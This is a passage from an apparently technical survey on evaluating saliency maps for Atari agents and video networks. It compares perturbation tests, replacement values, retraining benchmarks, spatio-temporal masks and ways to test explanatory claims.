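SARFA had the best advantage score in every game except Breakout, which fits its purpose of separating the chosen action from the others. On the Q-value, occlusion did best in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME did best in the other two games. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. This makes sense, because the score reflects how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

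Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so a score of 3.08 means that partly restored frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the complete frame. This isn't necessarily a fault. Occlusion gives negative scores to things that lower the Q-value, so its maps may restore the pellets first and the ghosts last, and a maze full of pellets with no ghosts is worth more. The Greydanus score has no sign, so its maps restore ghosts early, which may explain part of the gap between 3.08 and 0.66. The agent may also overestimate frames unlike any it trained on, and the test can't distinguish these overestimates from frames that are worth more.

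With 1,000 frames, the average of 3.08 has a standard error of about 0.1, or somewhat more because neighbouring frames resemble each other. So occlusion's average lead over RISE is real. But a standard deviation of 3.2 makes the average a poor guide to any single frame, and people usually want to explain a particular decision.

### When the replacement value picks the winner

Changing the replacement value from black to noise overturned many of these results. Huber and colleagues then changed the replacement value that the maps themselves used, and the results turned around again:

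| Game and output | Map | Test with black | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | Occlusion, black | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.54 ± 1.3 |
| | Occlusion, grey | 0.32 ± 0.2 | 2.98 ± 3.5 |
| | Random | 0.53 ± 0.8 | 0.85 ± 1.5 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | SARFA, black | 1.70 ± 0.8 | −0.74 ± 1.3 |
| | SARFA, blur | 0.23 ± 0.4 | 1.12 ± 1.0 |
| | Random | 0.06 ± 0.3 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | Occlusion, black | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 0.56 ± 1.0 |
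| | Occlusion, grey | 0.50 ± 0.5 | 3.54 ± 2.3 |
| | Random | 0.51 ± 0.4 | 0.88 ± 1.1 |

In Pac-Man, black occlusion is worse than a random map in the noise test but nearly six times as good as one in the other test. Grey occlusion has the opposite pattern. Grey probably suits the noise test because it is the average of uniform noise, so a layer that averages over neighbouring pixels responds similarly to both. Blur did well only on the noise test, although it was supposed to make maps less dependent on a particular colour.

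In the original comparison, random maps had the highest advantage score with noise in Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the best method) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). Given standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2, these are ties, so no method clearly beat a random map on this measure in either game. RISE performed most consistently, with Pac-Man Q-value scores of 1.01 on black and 1.10 on noise, but it scored far below occlusion whenever occlusion's colour matched the one used in the test.

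Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can identify the most relevant region in general. A black SARFA map of Pac-Man shows which objects' presence matters for the choice of action, because black erases objects from a black maze. A black occlusion map shows the same for the state value. They advise deciding on the question first and then searching for suitable settings, instead of adjusting the settings until the map looks reasonable.

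That is good advice, but I would give the black test more weight than the noise test in these games, because a black patch usually leaves something close to a possible Pac-Man screen, while the agent could never encounter a screen full of noise. The black test scores are still somewhat inflated, because Huber and colleagues tuned the methods on the same kind of test they used to compare them.

### Perturbation on both sides

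When a deletion test with black is run on a black-occlusion map, it first removes the patch that occlusion scored highest. This repeats the measurement that produced the map, so occlusion is bound to start well, an advantage that gradient maps don't have.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, to show that the way a test changes pixels affects which maps it favours. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is what occlusion measures, so occlusion has the best possible deletion score. The paper proves that RISE does too. Adding random noise $\xi$ to the pixel instead changes the output by $w_i \xi$, which depends on the weight but not on the pixel's brightness, so the noise test favours gradient maps.

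Suppose the noise lies between 0 and 1, so that it averages 0.5:

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Change from black | Average change from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dark | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The bright pixel matters more if we remove pixels by turning them black, but the dark pixel matters more if we remove them by adding noise. Both rankings are correct. We already know everything about this model, so more careful measurement would not settle which map is better.

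Picard and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement value. Someone who wants a particular method to rank first can probably find a replacement value that puts it there.

Using insertion alone may not show whether a map is faithful. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because it is so similar to the way perturbation maps are made, and Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were steadier across 11 replacement values. For the Atari agents, however, insertion was not steady. Insertion also starts from a fully hidden image, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far from anything the network saw in training. Deletion collects most of its score on more normal images. A map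 may therefore get a high insertion score by quickly revealing something recognisable, even if the network relies on something else in the complete image.

### More than one replacement value

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated the problem like the design of a psychological test. Each image acts as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, and the researchers measure whether the judges agree:

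$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $\alpha$ is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. On a small classifier, they found that common faithfulness scores could be unreliable in this sense and changed with the replacement value, and that different scores did not measure the same thing. Researchers should therefore use several versions of a test, as Huber and colleagues did.

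Papers still differ in what they replace removed pixels with. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports results for two replacements. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses nine measures but only one replacement value for its deletion and insertion tests, the average colour of the training images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that scores also depend on how many pixels are removed at a time and whether the test tracks the predicted label or the correct one. For an agent, the choice between tracking the Q-value and the advantage is just as important.

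Averaging the scores from the two tests can also hide a method's failure on one of them. In Pac-Man, black occlusion has an average Q-value score of 1.81 and grey occlusion has 1.65, so they look almost interchangeable, although each does well only on the test where the other fails. Reporting the scores separately is more informative.

The ideal solution would be a better replacement value. Picard and colleagues want one that removes information without making the image too unusual, but none of the existing values they tested, including in-painting, did both. With most of these values, the network confidently predicted some label even when the whole image had been replaced. They propose searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and using its pixels as the replacement. They report a better compromise between the two goals, but each network then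 needs its own replacement, which makes networks harder to compare.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises maps directly for the insertion and deletion scores. This is reasonable for someone who accepts those scores as the definition of faithfulness, but for anyone else a high score is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because the map was optimised for it.

Other definitions of faithfulness have the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several that are not equivalent. One requires the scores in a map to add up to the difference between the outputs on the original image and the fully hidden image. Shapley values meet this requirement by construction, even though they give the "either" and "both" agents identical maps.

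### Training a new network on what is left

The out-of-distribution objection to occlusion also applies to all of these tests. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) avoids this by training a new network from scratch on images with pixels removed. The procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and measures the new network's accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means the map ranked important pixels highly. Because training is partly random, it is repeated five times for each method and share of removed pixels, so comparing five methods at three shares requires training 75 networks.

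The new network may use evidence that the old one didn't. If a map correctly marks patch A for an agent that uses only A, and patch B contains the same information, the retrained network can use B instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map looks wrong. ROAR also assesses a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map of a particular frame is faithful.

It has a further bias that matters for coarse maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two "maps" that contain no information about any network. One removes random scattered pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining on bird photographs:

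| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is a much better explanation by ROAR's standard because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which lets a network infer what was in a small hole but not in a large one.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. The improvements were sometimes small, and Grad-CAM, which is already blurry, gave no clear result.

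This casts doubt on some good results for Extremal Perturbation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Extremal Perturbation and Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method. The paper suggests that this may be because their maps are smoother, and smoothing its own maps raised their scores to a similar level. A coarse map can therefore score higher than a fine one on a retraining test, even when the fine one contains more information about the network.

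Retraining is also awkward for agents because the frames they see depend on how they play, whereas a classifier's training images are fixed. An agent that learns from masked frames will play differently, see different frames and perhaps develop another strategy.

### Systems with a known answer

The cleanest test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Researchers do this for classifiers by adding an artificial feature that determines the label. Huber and colleagues doubt that this can be done as easily for agents, because there is no ready dataset to alter and it isn't clear how an artificial feature should affect long-term decisions. Greydanus and colleagues got around this by adding hint pixels and training agents to imitate an expert, but the hint pixels were much simpler than anything in the game.

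In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient methods can analyse. Their two versions exactly reproduce the reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 games they tested. The console is complicated, but its designers specified every step from the joystick to the pixels, so researchers can check whether a saliency method finds the parts that produced a pixel.

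Maier and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two neuroscientists applied their field's standard methods to a processor from the same family as the Atari's. They found structure that looked meaningful but did not explain how the chip works.

Maier and colleagues have built the test object and shown on a few examples that gradients through it make sense, but they have not yet used it to rank saliency methods. Perturbation methods should be easy to try, since the console has only 128 bytes of memory and a researcher can change one byte and run the program again. Success would be encouraging, but people wrote the console's program, and a trained agent may organise its computation quite differently.

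Another way to avoid relying on the network's raw outputs is to delete parts of the screen while the agent keeps playing and measure how far its performance falls. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) uses this method on Breakout.

### Maps that move when the picture doesn't

All these tests compare maps on given frames. Another question is whether a map would stay the same on a nearly identical frame. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *ARB4WM* for four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of how its surroundings change and uses it to train its policy. The task was to reach a target with a simulated arm. Their occlusion maps of one 64 × 64 frame tracked the agent's average action.

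They then made occlusion maps of the same frame after adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to disrupt the agent. Five kinds of attack aimed at different parts of the agent, such as its policy or its value estimate. The frame looked almost the same to a person, but the maps changed. Between 3.0% and 3.7% of the total saliency fell on the target in the original frame, depending on the agent, and this dropped to between 1.8% and 2.8% after the attacks. The centre of the map moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two.

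This shows that an occlusion map can fail to carry over to a frame that looks identical. It doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, because the attacks were designed to change what happens inside the agent, and a faithful map ought to change with it. The evidence is also limited, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, since it comes from the twentieth frame of one run of one task. The saliency results include no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so it isn't clear that the maps shifted because of the attacks specifically. A more direct test would look for a tiny change to the frame that leaves the agent's action and internal state almost the same, and see whether the map still changes.

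## Video, past frames and memory

In Breakout, the ball's position may determine the action just before the ball reaches the paddle but hardly matter half a second earlier. A map that includes time has to score each region at each moment. Most methods for doing this come from work on video classifiers.

A patch that stays in one place soon stops covering a moving object. If a ball moves four pixels per frame, a 12-pixel patch covers it for about three frames and then covers empty space. Blanking a whole frame doesn't solve this, because one black frame in the middle of a clip creates a flicker that never appeared in training, and the flicker itself may change the output.

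Time also multiplies the number of cells. A clip of 16 frames with a 7 × 7 grid on each has 784 cells. The additive estimate for single images gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{N/K}$ for $N$ masks and $K$ cells, so 4,000 masks would give 2.3 instead of 9.0. Restoring the ratio would take 16 times as many masks, or 64,000. RISE's published formula gives 256 times as many, about a million, and every run has to process 16 frames.

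*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) adapted six methods to video, including RISE, LIME and occlusion, and kept the number of cells low. Its version of RISE uses 1,000 masks on a grid of 196 cells, four in time by 7 × 7 in space. The estimated ratio is again 2.3. In a 16-frame clip, each cell lasts four frames, so the map can't separate the frame before a bounce from the frame after it. *REVEX* filled hidden cells with blur because black cells kept the networks from recognising the action, whichever region they covered.

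In tests by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, LIME, with superpixels that extend through time, had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks. RISE had by far the best score on "average drop", which uses the map as a mask and measures how much confidence the network loses. One network lost 0.8% with RISE's maps and 11.2% with LIME's. This measure seems more likely to penalise sparse maps than to favour them, because it perturbs low-scoring regions most and a sparse map has many of them. RISE gives even irrelevant regions a positive score, so its maps probably hid little of the clip. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect instead that the measure favours sparse maps.

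### One mask for the whole clip

Extremal Perturbation optimises its mask and needs no random sample. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, first extended it in the obvious way. A single mask $M$ covers all $T$ frames of the clip $X$, and the area limit applies to the clip as a whole:

$$M_v = \underset{\|M\|_1 = vTHW}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \Phi_c(M \otimes X)$$

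Here $\Phi_c$ is the probability of label $c$, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of a frame, and $v$ is the share of the clip that stays sharp. With 16 frames and $v$ = 5%, the mask can keep 5% of every frame sharp or 80% of one frame.

This version, EP-3D, used that freedom poorly, and the regions it kept jumped around between frames. On R(2+1)D, a network whose convolutions cover both space and time, the masks favoured the first and last frames. On VGG16LSTM, which reads frames one by one and carries a memory forward, they favoured the earliest frames.

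STEP (Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation) adds a smoothness penalty. It averages the mask inside an ellipsoid 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and seven frames long, at many positions in the clip. It then sorts the averages and compares them with a list of ones and zeros, as the area penalty does with single pixels. An average reaches 1 only if the mask keeps everything inside the ellipsoid, so the penalty favours compact regions that last for several frames.

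An example that uses only the time dimension shows the effect. Suppose a mask keeps six of 12 frames and each average covers three consecutive frames, which gives ten averages and a target of five ones and five zeros. If the mask keeps frames 4 to 9, the averages are 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, 1, 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and the penalty is 0.78. If it keeps every other frame, the averages alternate between ⅔ and ⅓, and the penalty is 1.11.

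Li and colleagues tested this on two sets of videos. UCF101-24 shows people performing 24 kinds of action, with a box around the person. EPIC-Kitchens is first-person cooking footage, and here the networks had to name an object, such as a cupboard. The test sets had five clips per class. These are the percentages of hits in the pointing game:

| Method | UCF, R(2+1)D | UCF, VGG16LSTM | EPIC, R(2+1)D | EPIC, VGG16LSTM |
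|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 35.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| EP-3D | 47.6 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| EP-3D, equal area in every frame | 47.4 | 53.2 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| EP-3D, averaged over seven frames | 50.3 | 54.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| STEP | 56.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

STEP had the best results in three columns, but two much simpler fixes did slightly better on UCF with VGG16LSTM. No method reached 10% on EPIC-Kitchens, where the objects are small and the camera moves quickly, which also makes the boxes inaccurate.

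In a second pointing game, which tested timing, Li and colleagues joined each action clip to footage without the action and checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the action. STEP succeeded on 47% of clips with R(2+1)D and 49% with VGG16LSTM, compared with 34% and 31% for EP-3D. Averaging over five neighbouring frames reached 46% and 47%, so ordinary smoothing gives nearly all of the gain. A backpropagation method built for recurrent networks did better still on VGG16LSTM, with 57%.

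On EPIC-Kitchens, R(2+1)D needed an average of 6.4% of the clip to keep its original confidence, while VGG16LSTM needed 15.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that VGG16LSTM gets almost no signal from a frame if too little of it remains.

### Which test to trust

In the journal version, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, used more clips, replaced VGG16 with ResNet50 and added Something-Something V2, a set of videos whose labels describe movements with arbitrary objects, such as "putting something onto something". They also wanted a test that didn't depend on boxes drawn by people. Before choosing one, they measured how consistently each candidate ranks explanation methods across videos:

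$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\, \rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

The rank correlation $\rho_{pq}$ is high if the methods rank in the same order on videos $p$ and $q$. The weight $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat a random map on video $p$.

Deletion was far less reliable than insertion. On average, random maps scored better than Grad-CAM under deletion. In one example, deleting a random 20% of a clip's pixels lowered the network's confidence more than deleting Grad-CAM's top 20%, even though a person could recognise the randomly deleted clip more easily. Li and colleagues attribute this to the scattered holes left by random deletion, which can act like an adversarial attack, and they dropped deletion from their comparison.

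That is a sensible reason to distrust deletion, but it doesn't show that insertion is right, because a test with the same bias on every video can also rank methods consistently. Li and colleagues note that smooth, continuous maps, which STEP was designed to produce, score better on insertion, probably because they restore connected regions early.

The table shows insertion scores for R(2+1)D when pixels return in small square patches. XRAI, one of the methods listed, sums gradient-based scores over connected regions of the clip.

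| Method | UCF101-24 | EPIC-Kitchens | Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| XRAI | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

With the recurrent network, STEP came within 0.01 of the best method on all three datasets. In the last column, Grad-CAM unexpectedly did best on Something-Something, the dataset that depends most on movement, even though it produces only two distinct maps for 16 frames. Li and colleagues infer that R(2+1)D may rely on regions that continue through time. The test itself could also explain the result, because a map that hardly changes over time restores the same region in many frames at once. This brings back the movement in that region, whether or not the network needs all of those frames.

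### What smoothing hides

Li and colleagues varied the length of the ellipsoid. Eight frames worked best overall, raising STEP's insertion score with R(2+1)D from 0.761 to 0.805 on UCF101-24 and from 0.448 to 0.520 on EPIC-Kitchens. With 14 frames, the scores fell to 0.784 and 0.495.

A region that the mask keeps for one frame fills only about a fifth of an ellipsoid eight frames long. The penalty therefore pushes the mask either to keep the region in neighbouring frames too or to drop it. If a Breakout agent's choice depended only on the frame in which the ball touched the paddle, a smooth mask would either show a longer stretch of frames around the contact or miss the contact.

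Smoothing also makes it harder to see whether the order of frames matters. A mask may mark frames 5 to 8 without showing whether the network's output depends on their order. Even an unsmoothed map can't show this, because it has only one score per frame. Testing for order requires a different perturbation, such as playing the marked frames backwards.

### Patches that follow the object

Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, kept the sliding patch of ordinary occlusion but made it move with the picture. Their method, AOSA, works as follows:

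1. Place a grid of points on the first frame. For a 112 × 112 clip, a spacing of 8 pixels gives 196 points.
2. Estimate the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames, and move each point along with it.
3. Cover a 16 × 16 square around the point in every frame. The squares form a tube through the clip.
4. Join each tube to the three whose movements are most similar, since they probably cover parts of the same object.
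5. Run the network with each joined set of tubes hidden and record the output.

On UCF101 with the R3D network, AOSA had an insertion score of 0.646, compared with 0.585 for a stationary occlusion block. Their deletion scores were almost equal. In the pointing game, AOSA hit the acting person in 68.2% of cases and the stationary block did so in 52.2%. AOSA took 0.73 seconds per map, while STEP took 18.7 seconds.

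A tube runs through the whole clip and gets the same score in every frame, so the map can show that the ball mattered but not when. Tracking starts in the first frame, so a Breakout ball served later would have no tube of its own. Gaya-Morey and colleagues point out that tracking works poorly with camera cuts and with objects that enter later. In their tests, extending a block through time without tracking gave a better deletion score than AOSA (0.34 against 0.40) and a slightly worse insertion score (0.60 against 0.62). The joining step also works poorly on Breakout, because it compares the directions in which points move, and most of the screen doesn't move.

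### Hiding frames instead of regions

If the question is only when something mattered, the mask needs just one value per frame. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, learned such masks by gradient descent, looking for a short, mostly continuous stretch of frames whose removal lowers the label's score. Their mask "freezes" the video instead of blanking it:

$$x'_t = (1 - m_t)\, x_t + m_t\, x'_{t-1}$$

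Where $m_t$ is 1, the previous frame repeats, so the picture stays realistic but the movement stops. A second perturbation reverses the order of the marked frames without changing the frames themselves.

The I3D network treats time much like a third dimension of space, while a convolutional LSTM processes frames in order. On the Something-Something dataset, the average mask marked 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM, which suggests that I3D reacts to shorter events. The mask lengths depend on how heavily the method penalises long masks.

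In one clip, two objects moved past each other, and I3D gave the correct label a probability of 0.999. Freezing the marked frames lowered it to 0.002, and reversing them lowered it to 0.414. For a clip of someone clapping, freezing also lowered the probability sharply, but reversing left it at 0.999, because clapping looks much the same backwards. Reversing entire clips showed the same pattern across datasets. I3D's F1 score fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Something-Something, but only from 0.86 to 0.80 on a set of simple actions such as waving and running.

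Repeating the previous frame avoids the flicker but can change the apparent motion. Suppose the ball's horizontal positions in the four stacked Breakout screens are 10, 14, 18 and 22. Freezing the last screen gives 10, 14, 18, 18, and the ball appears to have stopped. Freezing the third gives 10, 14, 14, 22, so a network that estimates speed from the last two screens would double its estimate. The output may change because of this false speed, even if the network could get everything in the third screen from the others.

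### Several sets of frames that are each enough

Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so removing one often has little effect, just as removing one patch has little effect on the "either" agent. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) deals with this by searching for small sets of frames, where each set is enough for the prediction.

The search removes frames one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least. For a 16-frame clip this takes 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 runs. It then restores frames in reverse order until the probability is close enough to the original. It sets those restored frames aside and repeats the search on the rest, until the remaining frames can't support the label. For the "either" agent, this search would return A and B as two separate answers, which a single extremal mask can't do.

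Wijayasingha replaces each removed frame with the nearest earlier frame that remains. For a clip labelled "approaching something with your camera", two frames were enough, one with the object far away and one with it close.

| Dataset and network | Frame subsets | Grad-CAM | Shapley estimate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, MC3-18 | 0.764 | 0.737 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| UCF101, R3D-18 | 0.699 | 0.543 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
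| Something-Something, V-JEPA 2 | 0.783 | 0.511 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Something-Something, TimeSformer | 0.657 | 0.410 | 0.463 | 0.460 |

These are insertion scores for whole frames. The scores for the Shapley order barely differ from those for a random order, which fits the idea that near-duplicate frames share the credit, so no single frame stands out. But the search chose its order using the same probability that the test measures, which gave it a large advantage. Another table in the paper shows how well the chosen frames preserve the prediction, but it lists identical figures for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, which must be an error.

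Testing every subset of $T$ frames would take $2^T$ runs, or 65,536 for 16 frames. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) therefore measures how seven fixed perturbations change a video object detector's average accuracy, including tests of frame order and of reliance on early frames. The results show whether the detector uses temporal information at all, but they don't provide a map for any individual clip.

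### Separate masks for where and when

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, object that a single mask over space and time mixes up spatial and temporal evidence. A classifier that labels a clip "put down plate" may have recognised the plate and guessed the action, or recognised the downward movement and guessed the object. It fails in the first case if a hand covers the plate, and in the second if someone lowers a flat lid.

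The method learns two masks together. The appearance mask has a value for every pixel and blurs what it hides. The motion mask has one value per frame and replaces each dropped frame with the nearest frame it keeps. A penalty stops the appearance mask from marking regions in dropped frames, which the network never receives. The area penalty applies only to masks that exceed their area limit, so masks can be smaller than the limit. On two datasets, the appearance masks used about a fifth of the area allowed.

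In most comparisons the method had the lowest deletion score, ahead of STEP and Extremal Perturbation. It did worse on insertion, which Vasu and colleagues attribute to the larger masks of the other methods. A very sparse mask also leaves most pixels unranked, which could hurt the method in the later stages of an insertion test.

The two masks don't cleanly separate appearance from motion. Some of the classifiers have separate noun and verb outputs, and the noun is supposed to shape the appearance mask while the verb shapes the motion mask. When Vasu and colleagues measured the gradients, the unintended influence was about as strong as the intended one, with median ratios of 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask. Something-Something has no separate nouns and verbs, so for that dataset they pushed the motion mask towards frames with a lot of visible movement. The resulting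 mask therefore partly reflects movement in the video rather than the network's behaviour.

### Video-language models

Video-language models give text answers to questions about a clip, and some accept well over a hundred frames. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) estimated Shapley values for frames and words in six of these models by blacking out whole frames and blanking out words of multiple-choice questions. In five of the six, the video contributed less than an equal share among the video, the question and the answer options. In models that take many frames, the average frame contributed much less than the average word.

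A video can be important even when each of its frames has a low score. If any one of 180 similar frames is enough and losing all of them lowers the output by 0.45, each frame's Shapley value is only 0.0025. Pollard and Wray therefore also add up the absolute values of the scores for the whole video. That sum can overstate the video's importance, because it ignores signs, so random errors in 180 estimates accumulate instead of cancelling. VideoLLaMA3, the only model in which the video contributed strongly, also had the most frames, and noise may account for part of its result.

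Researchers can also hide frames inside the model, which avoids choosing a replacement value. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) let a model encode every frame normally, then blocked attention to one of them in nearly all later layers. Blocking the most attended frame raised accuracy on a hallucination test from a baseline of 27.12% to 29.29%. Blocking a random frame lowered it to 26.61%, and blocking a frame other than the most attended one lowered it to 25.30%. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that the frames with the most attention provide the most useful evidence.

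The effect of blocking can also depend on the layer. *CircuitProbe* (2025) found that blocking an object's surroundings did the most damage in early and middle layers, while blocking the object became relatively more harmful in later ones.

### An agent that remembers

Video classifiers receive the whole clip at once, so a researcher can change any frame. Greydanus and colleagues studied Atari agents that receive one frame at a time and store information from earlier frames in an LSTM, a memory of 256 numbers that the network updates at every step. Their saliency method blurs only the newest frame, so an object can look unimportant when the memory still holds information about it from earlier frames.

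Suppose an agent's knowledge of the ball's path, $k_t$, follows the rule

$$k_t = 0.8\,k_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the ball is visible and 0 if it is blurred. With the ball always visible, $k_t$ settles at 1. Blurring the newest frame lowers it only to 0.8, although all of the agent's knowledge came from seeing the ball. Blurring the last $n$ frames leaves $0.8^n$, so removing at least 90% of that knowledge takes 11 frames.

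The Pong map that marked the agent's own paddle and not the ball is therefore consistent with either a fixed routine or a memory of the ball's path. To distinguish these, a researcher could replay the recorded frames with the ball painted out of the last 11, let the memory update as usual, and check whether the final action changes. If it didn't, the fixed routine would be more plausible.

Hiding an object for that long can make the frames look like a different game situation, though. A Breakout screen has no ball before a serve, so after 11 frames without one, the agent may choose "fire". The change in its action would then show how it responds to a missing ball, rather than how it had been using the ball's position.

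The problem is milder for agents that receive four stacked screens, because nothing older than the fourth screen can affect them. Hiding one spot in only the newest screen can leave the ball visible in up to three older ones, and hiding the same spot in all four may miss the ball in the older screens because it has moved. Painting out the ball wherever it appears in the stack avoids both errors and takes one extra run.

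Greydanus and colleagues also perturbed the memory directly. Its 256 numbers have no positions on the screen, so the researchers could not blur them. Instead, they shrank all the numbers by 1% at each time step and measured how much the policy changed. This reduces the memory's weight relative to the information from the current frame. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest immediately before the ball hit the paddle, while in Space Invaders there was no clear pattern.

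They call this result preliminary and reasonably caution that the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance just before contact. A control would be to shrink the numbers that encode the current frame by 1% at the same moments. If that effect peaked at the same time, the original peak would be weak evidence about memory in particular. Even if the control showed no such peak, the test shrinks the whole memory at once, so it couldn't show whether the agent was remembering the ball, the opponent or its own last move.

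## Whether a salient object is the reason for the behaviour

In one of Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout maps, the critic's saliency was concentrated on the far left of the brick wall while the agent dug a tunnel there. Tunnelling is a good strategy because a ball that gets through can bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, destroying bricks quickly. The map is evidence that changing those pixels changes the network's output, which isn't enough to conclude that the agent was aiming at the tunnel.

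An agent represents a tunnel if some feature inside its network responds to gaps in the wall as gaps, and not just to dark pixels in the upper left corner. The tunnel explains the behaviour if that feature is also why the agent moves its paddle as it does. An agent could detect tunnels and use them to estimate its return, but still choose every action by following the ball.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

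Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers derive explanations from saliency maps. They searched for papers that cited the original work on gradient maps, blur maps, object maps or maps from attention layers built into the agent. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 of the 90 papers they found.

All 46 claims treated the salient regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. For the first, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before. For the second, they turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.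 The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in several test games it mostly died of suffocation.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Another was that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when few cars remain to be overtaken, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

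The 87% reflects the habits of a few research groups more than those of the whole field, because 17 of the claims came from a single paper on a gradient method and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. But the lack of testing was widespread, since only two of the 11 papers tested any of their claims.

### Changing the pixels or changing the game

A game program keeps track of a state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and draws the screen from it. The network receives only the screen. Most saliency methods alter the screen after the program has drawn it, so the result may not match any possible state of the game. Atrey and colleagues prefer to alter the state and let the program draw the new screen. They distinguish three kinds of change:

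| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Breakout example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | altered | same | same | blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | altered | altered | same | sliding the wall sideways, tunnel included |
| Fat-hand | altered | altered | altered | moving the paddle, so that it can no longer reach the ball |

A "fat-hand" change unintentionally alters something else that matters, like a thick finger pressing two keys. Whether a change is fat-hand depends on the concept. For example, sliding the wall sideways preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel on the left".

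Atrey and colleagues also propose a template for claims based on saliency maps:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

In the tunnel example, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. A saliency map provides evidence only about $X$, so $R$ and $B$ need separate evidence.

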